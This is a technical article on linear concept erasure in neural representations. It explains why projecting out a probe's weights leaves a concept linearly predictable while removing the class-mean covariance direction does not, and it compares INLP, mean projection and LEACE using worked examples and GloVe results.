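# Covariance-based concept erasure compared with projecting out probe weights

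## Representations, linear probes and the aim of concept erasure

Concept erasure techniques edit the internal vectors of a neural network so that a linear model can no longer predict a chosen property from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes or whether a word is a noun. They are applied after training and don't change the network's parameters. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied an early version to word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words. They took differences such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", found the main directions among them, and zeroed the components of gender-neutral words' vectors along those directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, objected that this relies on intuition about which directions matter, and learned the directions from labelled examples instead. Most later work also learns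 directions from labelled examples, but different methods of doing so give different directions.

### Representations and labels

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, written x and called the representation. In the language model used in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of how such models come to encode concepts, x has 2,304 components. To make x easier to picture, suppose it has only two. Each input is then a point on a plane, and a data set is a cloud of points.

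Someone gives each input a label z, such as 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for a biography of a man. This divides the representations into two groups. The labels are the only information an erasure method has about the concept, so if they really track first names, the method will remove information about first names.

Brain imaging researchers faced the same problem with sensor readings in place of network activations. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example with two classes of points in the plane, one centred on (1.5, 0) and the other on (−1.5, 0). Both clouds are long and thin, and slope down to the right. The classes differ in their average first coordinate, but their average second coordinate is zero in both, so the second coordinate on its own carries no information about the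 class.

### Linear probes and their weights

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict the label from the representation. It multiplies each component of x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. The probe weights form a vector, w. On the sheet of paper, the probe is a straight line between the two colours, and w is the arrow at right angles to that line. Moving a dot parallel to the line leaves the prediction unchanged, while moving it along the arrow changes the prediction fastest.

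In the brain-imaging example, the classes differ along the first axis, but the arrow does not point along it. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the coordinate that carries no class information gets twice the weight of the one that does. This is not a fluke of training, because the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone and 0.04 for the second.

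Haufe and colleagues explain why with a simpler example. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the clean signal, so the right weights are (1, −1), and the second weight cancels noise. The second weight also cancels noise in the tilted clouds. Within either class, a point whose second coordinate is 0.1 too low has, on average, a first coordinate that is 0.2 too high, and adding twice the second coordinate removes this error.

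### Feature covariance and the covariance direction

The feature covariance Σ is the standard description of a cloud's tilt. It is a square table with one row and one column for each component of x. The diagonal entries give the variance of each component, and the off-diagonal entries give the covariance of each pair, meaning how far they rise and fall together. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, generated 800 random points in the plane and got variances of 0.95 and 3.43 and a covariance of −0.88. That cloud is taller than it is wide, and the minus sign means that it leans to the left as it rises. For a representation with 2,304 components, the table has more than five million entries, which have the same meaning.

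Σ makes no reference to the concept. The covariance direction, a, does: it is the vector of covariances between each component of x and the label. For a binary label it has a very simple form. Let p be the share of inputs with z = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean representations of the two classes. The covariance of x with z is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Since z is either 0 or 1, the mean of the product is just pμ₁, and the mean of z is p. Therefore

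a = pμ₁ − p·E[x] = p(μ₁ − E[x]),

where E[x] is the overall mean. The second form appears in a proof in *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced least-squares concept erasure. The overall mean is itself a weighted average of the class means, pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, and substituting it gives

a = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The covariance direction is thus the vector from one class mean to the other, multiplied by a positive number. That number is 0.25 when the classes are balanced and 0.09 when one class makes up a tenth of the data. Imbalance makes the vector shorter but doesn't change its direction. In the brain-imaging example, with balanced classes, the means differ by (3, 0) and a is (0.75, 0), which lies along the first axis.

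The two arrows have an exact relation if the probe is a least-squares one, meaning that it minimises the mean squared error of its predictions. At the optimum, the probe's errors must have zero covariance with every component of x, because otherwise a small change to some weight would reduce the error further. Written out, that condition is Σw = a, and so (as long as Σ has an inverse)

w = Σ⁻¹a.

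In the example, pooling both clouds gives a Σ with 3.27 and 0.15 on the diagonal and −0.30 off it. The second row of Σw = a is then −0.30w₁ + 0.15w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 2w₁. The probe weights and the covariance direction are therefore about 63 degrees apart.

The directions a and Σ⁻¹a coincide if Σ scales a without turning it, as happens when all components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Representations in trained networks rarely meet this condition. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) compares the two formulas and notes that they generally give different directions. Other linear classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, minimise other losses, so their weights need not equal Σ⁻¹a, but they also turn away from a. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) simulated two classes separated along the horizontal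 axis and added noise at various angles. The classifier weights turned away from the noise, while the covariance direction stayed on the axis.

The choice of units also matters. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1,000 multiplies its covariance with the label by 1,000 but divides its weight in an unregularised least-squares probe by 1,000.

### Removing a direction

Both arrows can serve as something to delete. The usual tool is orthogonal projection. Take an arrow u of length one and replace each representation x by

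x − (x·u)u,

where x·u, the dot product, measures how far x extends along u. On paper, every dot slides parallel to the arrow until it hits the line that passes through the origin at right angles to it. Each dot lands on the nearest point of that line, and a second application changes nothing. When the arrow is a probe's weight vector, the operation is a nullspace projection. The probe then computes the same total for every input, which makes it useless.

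In the brain-imaging example, projecting out the covariance direction sets the first coordinate to zero, which moves both class means to (0, 0). Projecting out the probe weights moves the means to (1.2, −0.6) and (−1.2, 0.6), which are still about 2.7 units apart, compared with 3 before the projection.

### What erasure is for

Researchers erase concepts for two rather different reasons. One is to keep a classifier from using a protected attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues were concerned with hiring and loan decisions, which should not depend on race, gender or age. Their method splits a trained classifier into an encoder, which produces the representation, and a final linear layer, which makes the decision. If no linear model can predict the attribute from the edited representation better than a constant guess would (a condition called linear guardedness), the final layer has no linear trace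 of the attribute to use.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés, with realistic details such as a company's name and culture. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over White and female over male candidates, even though the prompts warned against bias. Karvonen and Marks then computed race and gender directions from differences between group means and shifted each representation's component along them to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps typically fell below 1%. They chose the midpoint because setting the component to zero had left some models unable to give valid answers. They also divided each coordinate of the mean difference by its standard deviation, so their direction is, strictly, neither a nor w.

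The other reason to erase a concept is to find out whether a model relies on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) points out that a successful probe can't settle this, because the network may never use the information the probe extracts. The paper cites earlier work by Hewitt and Liang in which probes beat chance even on linguistically meaningless labels. Its alternative, amnesic probing, is to remove the property from the representation, let the network continue, and measure how its behaviour changes. If word prediction gets worse once part of speech is removed, the network was presumably using part of speech.

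Recent papers still use this reasoning. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defines a concept's effect under erasure as the difference between the model's predictions before and after the erasure. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) studies networks trained on brain recordings, and counts a feature as used by the network only if erasing it lowers task performance more than a random erasure does.

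For fairness, the main requirement is that no usable trace of the attribute remains, and losing some other information may be acceptable. Such losses matter more when testing whether a model relies on a concept such as part of speech. If the edit also destroys information about word meaning, the model will get worse for reasons unrelated to part of speech, and the experimenter will draw the wrong conclusion. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) made this a central argument for removing as few directions as possible.

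### Two vectors with one name

Many papers refer to "the concept direction" as though there were only one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a classifier's weight vector as aligned with the concept direction, but does not treat it as ground truth. Karvonen and Marks call the difference in mean activations the standard way to find a concept vector. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a safety audit of models that handle images and text, lists mean differences, classifier weights and erasure methods together as estimators.

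The word "probe" can also refer to either vector. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses "mass-mean" for the plain difference of class means and calls it the probe direction. In *Compositional Unalignment*, the mass-mean probe is that difference multiplied by a slightly regularised inverse covariance, which makes it essentially w.

| Source | Name for the difference of class means | Name for the classifier-style vector |
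| --- | --- | --- |
| Haufe and colleagues | activation pattern | extraction filter |
| Pahde and colleagues | pattern-based concept activation vector | filter-based concept activation vector |
| *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* | mass-mean probe direction | IID-corrected direction |
| *Compositional Unalignment* | difference of means | mass-mean probe |

Haufe and colleagues thought that confusing filters with patterns could do real harm. A brain-computer interface needs the filter, because it has to read a signal as accurately as possible. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, and one who went by large classifier weights might remove tissue unrelated to the function of interest. Concept erasure resembles surgery in that both remove something, but the
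analogy doesn't settle which direction to remove from a neural network, because later layers might in principle be sensitive to either. The probe weights and the covariance direction usually differ, removing them has different effects, and it is not obvious which of them, if either, captures the concept.

Four methods give different answers in practice:

- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the label, projects out its weights, and repeats the two steps until no new classifier does better than guessing the majority class.
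- Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE, 2022) trains a projection and a linear probe against each other, with the projection adjusted to make the probe's predictions as bad as possible.
- Mean projection (2022) applies a single orthogonal projection that removes the difference between the class means.
- Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE, 2023) computes, from Σ and a, the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change to the representations.

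*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* calls its eraser "LEACE-style", but the eraser uses an orthogonal projection and does not use the covariance matrix Σ, so with a binary label it is the same as mean projection.

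## Why removing a probe's weights leaves the concept predictable

A nullspace projection makes one probe useless, but erasure has to do this for every linear probe, including those not yet trained. Training probes one at a time can't verify that. *LEACE* proves a theorem that covers all linear probes at once. The theorem depends only on the class means and explains why deleting probe weights usually fails.

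### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor computes a score c + v·x, where v is any vector of weights and c is a constant. A loss function L measures how bad the score is, given the label. Squared error and the losses used in logistic regression and support vector machines are all convex in the score, which means their graphs never curve downwards.

With v = 0, the predictor makes the same guess for every input. A representation linearly guards the label if, for every non-negative convex loss, no choice of v and c achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* defines a guarded representation as one that is among the worst possible inputs for predicting the label. The two definitions are equivalent because a vector of zeros is a possible input and allows only constant guesses.

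An appendix to *LEACE* contains a data set small enough to follow by hand. The first coordinate and the label are each −1 or 1 at random, and the second coordinate is their sum. The four equally likely points are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) with label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) with label −1. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1).

The theorem is that a representation linearly guards the label exactly when all classes have the same mean. The classes in these four points have different means, so the points do not linearly guard their labels.

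The proof that equal means are enough uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex loss, the average loss over several scores is at least the loss at the average score. Suppose two inputs with label 1 get scores of 0.2 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. If both had received the average score of 0.5, the error would have been 0.25. So take any linear predictor and replace every input by the mean of its class. Each score becomes the average score of its class, and the expected loss can only fall or stay the same:

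E[L(c + v·x, z)] ≥ p·L(c + v·μ₁, 1) + (1 − p)·L(c + v·μ₀, 0).

If both class means equal the overall mean μ, the right-hand side is the expected loss of always guessing c + v·μ. The predictor therefore does no better than this constant guess, whatever its weights.

The converse needs only one loss. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, and its best constant guess gives every input the probability p. Now move the weights slightly away from zero in the direction v. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label, so the expected loss changes at the rate

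E[(p − z)(v·x)] = −v·a.

If a is not zero, choosing v = a makes this rate negative, and a small enough step beats the best constant guess. A guarded label must therefore have a = 0. Since a is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), zero covariance with the label and equal class means are the same condition. (*LEACE* gives a more general proof, for any number of classes.)

A single logistic probe is enough to test whether the concept is predictable for all convex losses. If the best possible logistic probe can't beat a constant guess, the class means are equal, so no support vector machine can reduce its loss either.

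The theorem does not cover accuracy, because the share of correct answers isn't a convex loss. Take six numbers on a line, with −1, −1 and 2 in one class and 1, 1 and −2 in the other. Both means are zero, so a probe trained on a convex loss cannot get a lower loss than it would with a weight of zero. Yet the rule "negative numbers belong to the first class" gets four of the six right. Equal means do guarantee that every linear score has the same average in each class, as *LEACE* also proves.

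### What a linear edit has to remove

Suppose an edit replaces x by Px + c, where P is a matrix. Adding a constant doesn't affect covariances, and multiplying by a matrix multiplies them by the same matrix, so

Cov(Px + c, z) = P·Cov(x, z) = Pa.

The edit therefore erases the concept, in the sense of linear guardedness, if and only if P sends the covariance direction a to zero (Pa = 0). How P acts on other directions doesn't change whether the concept is erased, but it greatly affects how much else the edit destroys.

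An orthogonal projection P that removes a single unit direction u maps a to Pa = a − u(u·a). This is zero only if a lies on the same line as u, so exactly one such projection works, namely mean projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection a year before *LEACE* showed that it guarantees linear guardedness.

Ravfogel and colleagues had found the same direction in 2022 for the special case of squared error. They showed that deleting the covariance direction raises the error of the best remaining least-squares prediction as much as deleting any single direction can. The lowest achievable error is then the variance of the label, the same error as the best constant guess.

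### Where the inverse in the probe weights comes from

Writing out the error of a least-squares probe shows what the inverse in w = Σ⁻¹a does. With the best constant already chosen, the mean squared error is

Var(z) − 2w·a + wᵀΣw.

The middle term rewards weights whose output covaries with the label. The last term is the variance of the probe's output, so it penalises weights that respond to variation of any kind. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = a again, so w = Σ⁻¹a. The inverse appears only because the variance is larger in some directions than in others. If the last term were the squared length of w, the best weights would be a itself.

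If we rotate the coordinates so that the components of x are uncorrelated, the probe's weight along each new axis is the covariance with the label divided by the variance along that axis. An axis with a tenth of the variance gets ten times the weight for the same covariance.

For the four points, Σ has 1 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, and a is (0, 1). The first coordinate is independent of the label, so its covariance with the label is zero. Solving Σw = a gives w = (−1, 1), which puts equally large weights on both coordinates. The probe subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives exactly the label because the second coordinate is the first plus the label. The first coordinate is useful only because it lets the probe subtract the noise that the two coordinates share. The heartbeat sensor example in the brain-imaging literature has the same structure, with the order of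 the sensors reversed.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues generalize from such examples by distinguishing forward models from backward models. A forward model describes how the data arise, treating each recording as a signal multiplied by a fixed vector, plus noise. This vector is called the pattern, and its entries give the strength of the signal in each channel. A backward model estimates the signal by multiplying the recording by a filter. A probe is a backward model, and w is its filter.

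They also prove that each filter has exactly one matching pattern if the leftover noise must be uncorrelated with the filter's output. For a single filter, the pattern is Σw divided by the variance of the output. The vector Σw contains the covariance of each component of x with the output w·x, which is the probe's score, so the pattern measures how strongly each component varies with that score.

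A least-squares probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹a, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations and a is their covariance with the label. The probe's pattern is Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹a = a, which is the covariance direction. Up to length, this direction can be computed without a probe by subtracting one class mean from the other.

Haufe and colleagues tested the distinction on simulated recordings with 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distractor 60% and random noise the rest. The signal and the distractor overlapped in one corner of the sensor grid. Over 100 data sets, the weights of unregularised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Multiplying the weights by Σ raised this to at least 0.96, and the plain covariance with the label did equally well. The weights were also large in a corner that contained only the distractor, and consistent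 enough there that a significance test would have flagged them.

The simulation slightly favors the covariance direction because the noise was uncorrelated with the label by construction. With real data, the covariance direction also includes anything else that correlates with the label. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, the covariance direction for gender will contain some of whatever the network uses to represent nursing. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this problem for brain processes that tend to occur together, and say that most of the methods they discuss can't separate them.

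Recent work applies the distinction to language models. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) classify a linear probe on a model's activations as a filter and the difference of means as a pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how far apart the two are. They took internal states from a model's written-out reasoning and copied each one into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. Then they trained logistic probes to predict from a state whether copying it would produce the right answer.

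Across 150 probes on two models, the weights were far from parallel to the patterns. The median cosine between them was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B (about 73 degrees) and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B (about 77 degrees). The patterns were nearly parallel to the differences of class means, with a median cosine of 0.99, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built their steering directions from class means instead of probe weights.

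That 0.99 is not guaranteed, because these were logistic probes. Haufe and colleagues note that Σw exactly equals the covariance of x with the label only for least squares without regularisation. For any other probe, Σw is still the covariance of x with the probe's score, but that can differ from the covariance of x with the label.

For a max-margin probe (a support vector machine), multiplying the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ does not always give the covariance direction. The probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points of each class, and points further away have no effect. On the four points, its weights are proportional to (−1, 1), the same as for least squares. Moving the point (1, 2) up to (1, 5) leaves the max-margin weights unchanged, because the point was already on the correct side of the boundary and only moves further from it. The move does change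 the class means and the covariances. The covariance direction is still vertical, but Σw is now proportional to (0.75, 4.94), about 9 degrees away from it. The least-squares weights become proportional to (−1.75, 1), and multiplying these by Σ still gives the vertical direction.

One exception is when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. The ideal logistic weights are then parallel to Σ⁻¹a, so multiplying them by Σ recovers the direction of a. In other cases, the difference may still be small, as it was for Mehrafarin and Konstas, but this is not guaranteed.

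Neuroscientists apply the formula to other classifiers anyway. Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, used it on regularised logistic regression to find which brain areas signal that a person is about to try something new. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses it on support vector machines. The aim in both is to find which measurements covary with the classifier's output, and Σw gives this for any linear classifier. For erasure, it is a poor substitute for a, because erasure requires Pa = 0 and even a small error in the direction leaves some of the class difference in place.

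### When the two directions agree

The probe weights and the covariance direction are parallel exactly when a is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σ scales a without turning it. This can hold even if the components of x are correlated or have unequal variances. Σ is the sum of the within-class covariance and a part due to the difference between the class means, which adds variance only along a. The condition therefore holds exactly when a is also an eigenvector of the within-class covariance. Elongated classes meet it if they stretch along the line between the class means or at right angles to it.

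Ridge regularisation also brings the two directions together. It adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w to the squared error, and the best weights become

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹a,

where I is the identity matrix. Along each uncorrelated axis, the weight is now the covariance with the label divided by the variance plus λ. Once λ is much larger than all the variances, every axis has nearly the same divisor and w is close to a/λ. The penalty makes large weights expensive, and cancelling noise takes large weights, so the probe does less of it.

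On the four points, the ridge weights are proportional to (−1, 1 + λ). Their angle to a is 45 degrees without a penalty, 27 degrees with λ = 1 and 6 degrees with λ = 9. At λ = 9 the probe still classifies all four points correctly, although two are close to the boundary.

Haufe and colleagues found the same tendency in their simulation, where penalizing the squared length of the logistic weights raised their correlation with the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76. They had tuned the penalty for prediction, and the penalty that predicts best generally leaves the weights well short of the pattern *a*. Mehrafarin and Konstas also used this kind of penalty, and their probes' weights were still more than 70 degrees from the patterns.

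### What one nullspace projection leaves

Now delete the probe weights and see what happens to the covariance direction. The projection takes away the part of a that lies along w:

Pa = a − w(wᵀa)/(wᵀw).

If θ is the angle between w and a, the part of a along w has length |a|cos θ. The remainder is perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras its length is |a|sin θ. The projection therefore multiplies the distance between the class means by sin θ.

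The angle θ between w and a is always less than 90 degrees, because w·a = aᵀΣ⁻¹a is positive. Removing w therefore always brings the class means closer together, but sometimes only slightly. If the variance along the widest axis of the data is 100 times the variance along the narrowest, θ can be as large as 79 degrees, in which case the projection leaves 98% of the distance between the means.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a related result about features represented as directions. The vector that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the vector that reads it out. Their dot product has to be close to 1 for the reading to be accurate, but long vectors can have a dot product of 1 while pointing in very different directions. If both vectors have lengths near 1, though, they must be closely aligned.

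In the four-point data, w = (−1, 1) and a = (0, 1) are 45 degrees apart. Removing w changes a to (0.5, 0.5) and moves the class means from (0, 1) and (0, −1) to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). All four points now lie on a diagonal line:

| Original point | Label | After removing w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) |

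The old probe gives every projected point a score of zero. A new least-squares probe, trained on the projected points, reduces the mean squared error to 0.8, compared with 1 for the best constant guess. Its scores from top to bottom are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. A cut-off at 0.4 classifies three of the four points correctly, compared with two for a cut-off at zero.

Each position on the diagonal equals the first coordinate plus half the label. Before the projection, the probe could subtract the first coordinate from the second and obtain the label exactly. After the projection, it can no longer do this, but the position still gives a noisy estimate of the label. Deleting a instead sets the second coordinate to zero. Every remaining position then holds one point of each class, so no classifier can tell the classes apart.

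Projecting out a probe's weights can leave the concept highly predictable. In Haufe and colleagues' example of tilted Gaussian clouds, the best linear classifier is right about 99% of the time before the projection, and a retrained one is still right about 90% of the time afterwards. Removing the covariance direction instead lowers the accuracy to 50%.

For the language-model probes, the figures in the next table use the pattern in place of a, which is reasonable given the cosine of 0.99.

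| Data | Angle between w and a | Distance between class means left after removing w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four points from *LEACE* | 45° | 71% |
| Two Gaussian clouds from Haufe and colleagues | 63° | 89% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, median probe of Mehrafarin and Konstas | about 73° | about 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, median probe of Mehrafarin and Konstas | about 77° | about 97% |

Predictability depends on both the remaining distance and the noise along the surviving direction. In the four-point data, 71% of the distance survives, but the new probe explains only 20% of the label's variance. The theorem still guarantees that some linear probe beats a constant guess as long as any distance is left.

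The probe's predictions depend on a representation x only through the number w·x, but removing w does not remove all the information about the label. The probe needs only one weighted sum that predicts the label, and erasure has to make all of them fail. The covariance between a weighted sum v·x and the label is v·a, so almost any choice of v gives a score that covaries with the label. The probe weights give the least noisy of these scores, and projecting them out leaves others that still predict the label.

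This misled experts too. In a comment on the online post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, the INLP and R-LACE papers' first author recalls that the R-LACE paper began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification.

Removing a probe's weights does erase the concept under some other training objectives. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for partial least squares, which looks for weights of length one whose output has the largest possible covariance with the label. Noise in the output doesn't reduce this covariance, so the weights don't need to cancel it, and the best choice is the vector a itself. This probe predicts the label less well than a least-squares probe, but deleting its weights erases the concept in one step.

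Ridge regression lies between the two. On the four points, deleting the weights of the ridge probe with λ = 9 leaves only 10% of the distance between the class means. A retrained least-squares probe can then reduce the squared error by less than 1%, compared with 20% after deleting the weights of the unpenalised probe.

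## Iterative nullspace projection: what repetition fixes and what it costs

A nullspace projection disables one probe but leaves others that still predict the label. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains another probe after each projection and projects again. INLP is still popular. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, counted 125 citations of it since 2024 in papers that mention neither mean projection nor LEACE.

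### The algorithm

INLP takes a set of representations with their labels and returns one projection matrix, P.

1. Start with P equal to the identity matrix, which changes nothing.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the projected representations Px.
3. Project out that classifier's weights, and fold this projection into P.
4. Return to step 2, and stop once a newly trained classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

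With two equally common classes, iterative nullspace projection can stop when a new probe's accuracy falls to 50%. Experimenters often fix the number of rounds in advance instead. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for word embeddings and 300 for BERT's representations of biographies.

With a binary label, the classifier has a single weight vector, so each round removes one dimension. With more classes, it has one weight vector per class, so a round can remove up to that many directions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased a grammatical label with 41 classes from BERT, INLP used 779 projections and mean projection used 41.

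### Why no round repeats an earlier one

After the first round, every representation has a zero component along the first probe's weights, w₁, so putting weight in that direction would not change a second probe's output. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the second probe's weights, w₂, are perpendicular to w₁ if the loss is convex and training uses stochastic gradient descent, starting from weights of zero. For a linear model, each training step adds a multiple of some input to the weights. None of the inputs has a component along w₁, so w₂ doesn't have one either.

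The same argument applies to every later round, so with a binary label, n rounds remove n perpendicular directions, and the final matrix is an orthogonal projection that removes them all. If training starts from random weights, w₂ can keep a component along w₁, and the product of the separate projections may not be a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this in their code by computing P from all the collected weight vectors.

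*LEACE* proves that P erases the concept only if it sends the covariance direction a to zero. An orthogonal projection does this only if a is a linear combination of the removed directions, so INLP must remove a too if it is to erase the concept. It does so over several iterations, and also removes every other direction in the span of the directions it projects out.

### The second round on the four points

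In the four-point example, removing w₁ = (−1, 1) left all the points on a diagonal line, where the label was still partly predictable. The only direction perpendicular to w₁ is that diagonal, so w₂ must lie along it. Projecting out w₂ sends all four points to (0, 0), which removes all other information along with the label.

The edit size (the mean squared distance between the original and edited points) is 0.5 for the first round and 2.5 for the second, or 3 in total. Mean projection has an edit size of 2 on the same points and leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

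This total loss can also occur in more than two dimensions. If the coordinates are rotated so that the components are uncorrelated, then with least-squares probes and unlimited data, INLP takes exactly as many rounds as there are different variances among the axes that have nonzero covariance with the label.

To see why, write sⱼ for the variance along axis j and aⱼ for its covariance with the label. The first probe has weights aⱼ/sⱼ. Each later probe solves the same least-squares problem, but with weights perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which gives

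Σwₖ = a + a combination of w₁, …, wₖ₋₁.

Solving for wₖ means dividing by the variances once more. After k rounds, the removed directions are therefore exactly the combinations of k vectors, whose entries are aⱼ/sⱼ, aⱼ/sⱼ², and so on up to aⱼ/sⱼᵏ. The concept is gone once a is one of these combinations, so there must be numbers b₁, …, bₖ with

1 = b₁/sⱼ + b₂/sⱼ² + … + bₖ/sⱼᵏ

for every axis j. This is a polynomial equation of degree k in 1/sⱼ, so it can hold for at most k different variances, and for any k variances suitable numbers exist.

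The four points have different variances along their two uncorrelated axes, about 2.62 and 0.38, so INLP needs two rounds. In a trained network, the variances are probably all different, and the label will covary at least slightly with every axis. INLP would then erase the whole representation if it ran until nothing was left to predict. Real runs stop earlier because accuracy falls to about chance well before that. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) similarly proves that, with max-margin probes, the representation keeps shrinking as long as INLP finds new directions, and can end up at zero.

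### Max-margin probes and the bulk of the data

The weights of a least-squares probe depend on every point, but most of the published INLP experiments used support vector machines, whose weights depend only on points near the boundary. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that such a probe does not use the interior of each class. Most of the points usually lie there, and they largely determine the class mean.

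They illustrate this with two data sets whose classes have the same outlines. In the first, points fill the outlines evenly, and removing the probe weights mixes the classes well. In the second, the points bunch up in parts of the outlines. This moves the class means but leaves the probe weights the same, and a new classifier still separates the projected classes fairly well.

Kumar and colleagues found that a max-margin probe can also use features unrelated to the concept. Suppose one coordinate encodes profession and another encodes gender, and the gender coordinate alone classifies everyone correctly. If profession also separates the people closest to the boundary, putting a little weight on it increases their distance from the boundary. The probe maximizes this distance, so it uses profession even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

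Projecting out such a probe can make a fair classifier unfair. For example, a probe might have a weight of 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender, while a separate profession classifier uses only the sign of the profession coordinate. Two people with a profession coordinate of 0.5 and gender coordinates of 1 and −1 get the same prediction before the projection. Afterward, their profession coordinates are −0.16 and 0.8, so the classifier assigns them different professions because of their gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't undo this mixing.

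Mean projection also has the underlying problem, because the covariance direction contains whatever else correlates with the label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) treats this as a general problem of linear erasure and cites Kumar and colleagues among its evidence.

### The comparison on GloVe

GloVe is a set of word embeddings from 2014. Ravfogel and colleagues took its 150,000 most common words and measured how far each vector extends along the difference between "he" and "she". The 7,500 words furthest in each direction became the male and female classes, and 7,500 words with little component either way became the neutral class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiments with mean projection:

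| Measure | Original | INLP | Mean projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier, three classes | 100% | 34.9% after 12 rounds | 34.18% after one step |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier, two classes | 100% | 50.51% after 14 rounds | 50.6% after one step |
| Changes among the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words | – | 43 | 8 |
| Changes among the 66 nearest neighbours of 22 given names | – | 56 | 24 |
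| Agreement with human similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |

Mean projection takes a single step, which removes one direction when there are two classes and two directions when there are three. With three classes, the directions run from the neutral mean to the female mean and from the neutral mean to the male mean.

The neighbour counts show how much each method disturbed besides gender. Random words such as "couch" and "negotiation" should keep their neighbours when gender is removed, and most of them did under mean projection. Some change is desirable for given names, but INLP's changes were often odd. The nearest neighbours of "sophia" changed from "anna", "lydia" and "julia" to "hagia", "antipolis" and "topkapi". The comparison is slightly unfair to INLP because these counts come from the full 35 rounds, more than twice as many as it needed to reduce accuracy to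 chance.

INLP seems to do better in the last row of the table, which gives scores on SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the correlation between their ratings and the similarity of the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues were surprised that removing information had raised it. They guessed that many word vectors contain a gender component that doesn't affect how people judge similarity. If so, INLP's extra rounds might be removing subtle traces of gender left behind by mean projection.

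Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by replacing the extra rounds with projections along random directions, favoring directions in which the vectors vary more. They ran each version 500 times. Mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average score of 0.478, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.50 that includes INLP's 0.489. Eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random projections gave 0.486. Even 35 random projections without any gender removal raised the score to 0.447. So most of the improvement comes from having fewer dimensions, not from removing gender. INLP's score also rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when the classifier was already close to chance, which is consistent with this explanation.

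On a test of stereotyped associations, such as the one between male names and careers, random projections after mean projection again brought the scores close to INLP's in most cases. But random projections alone mostly made the associations slightly stronger, so removing the gender direction first does seem to matter here.

### Outliers and the case for INLP

A few extreme points can pull a class mean away from most of the class. Mean projection then aligns the two means but leaves most of the two classes separated. In the earlier example of six numbers on a line, the 2 and the −2 had this effect, and a threshold still classified most of the numbers correctly.

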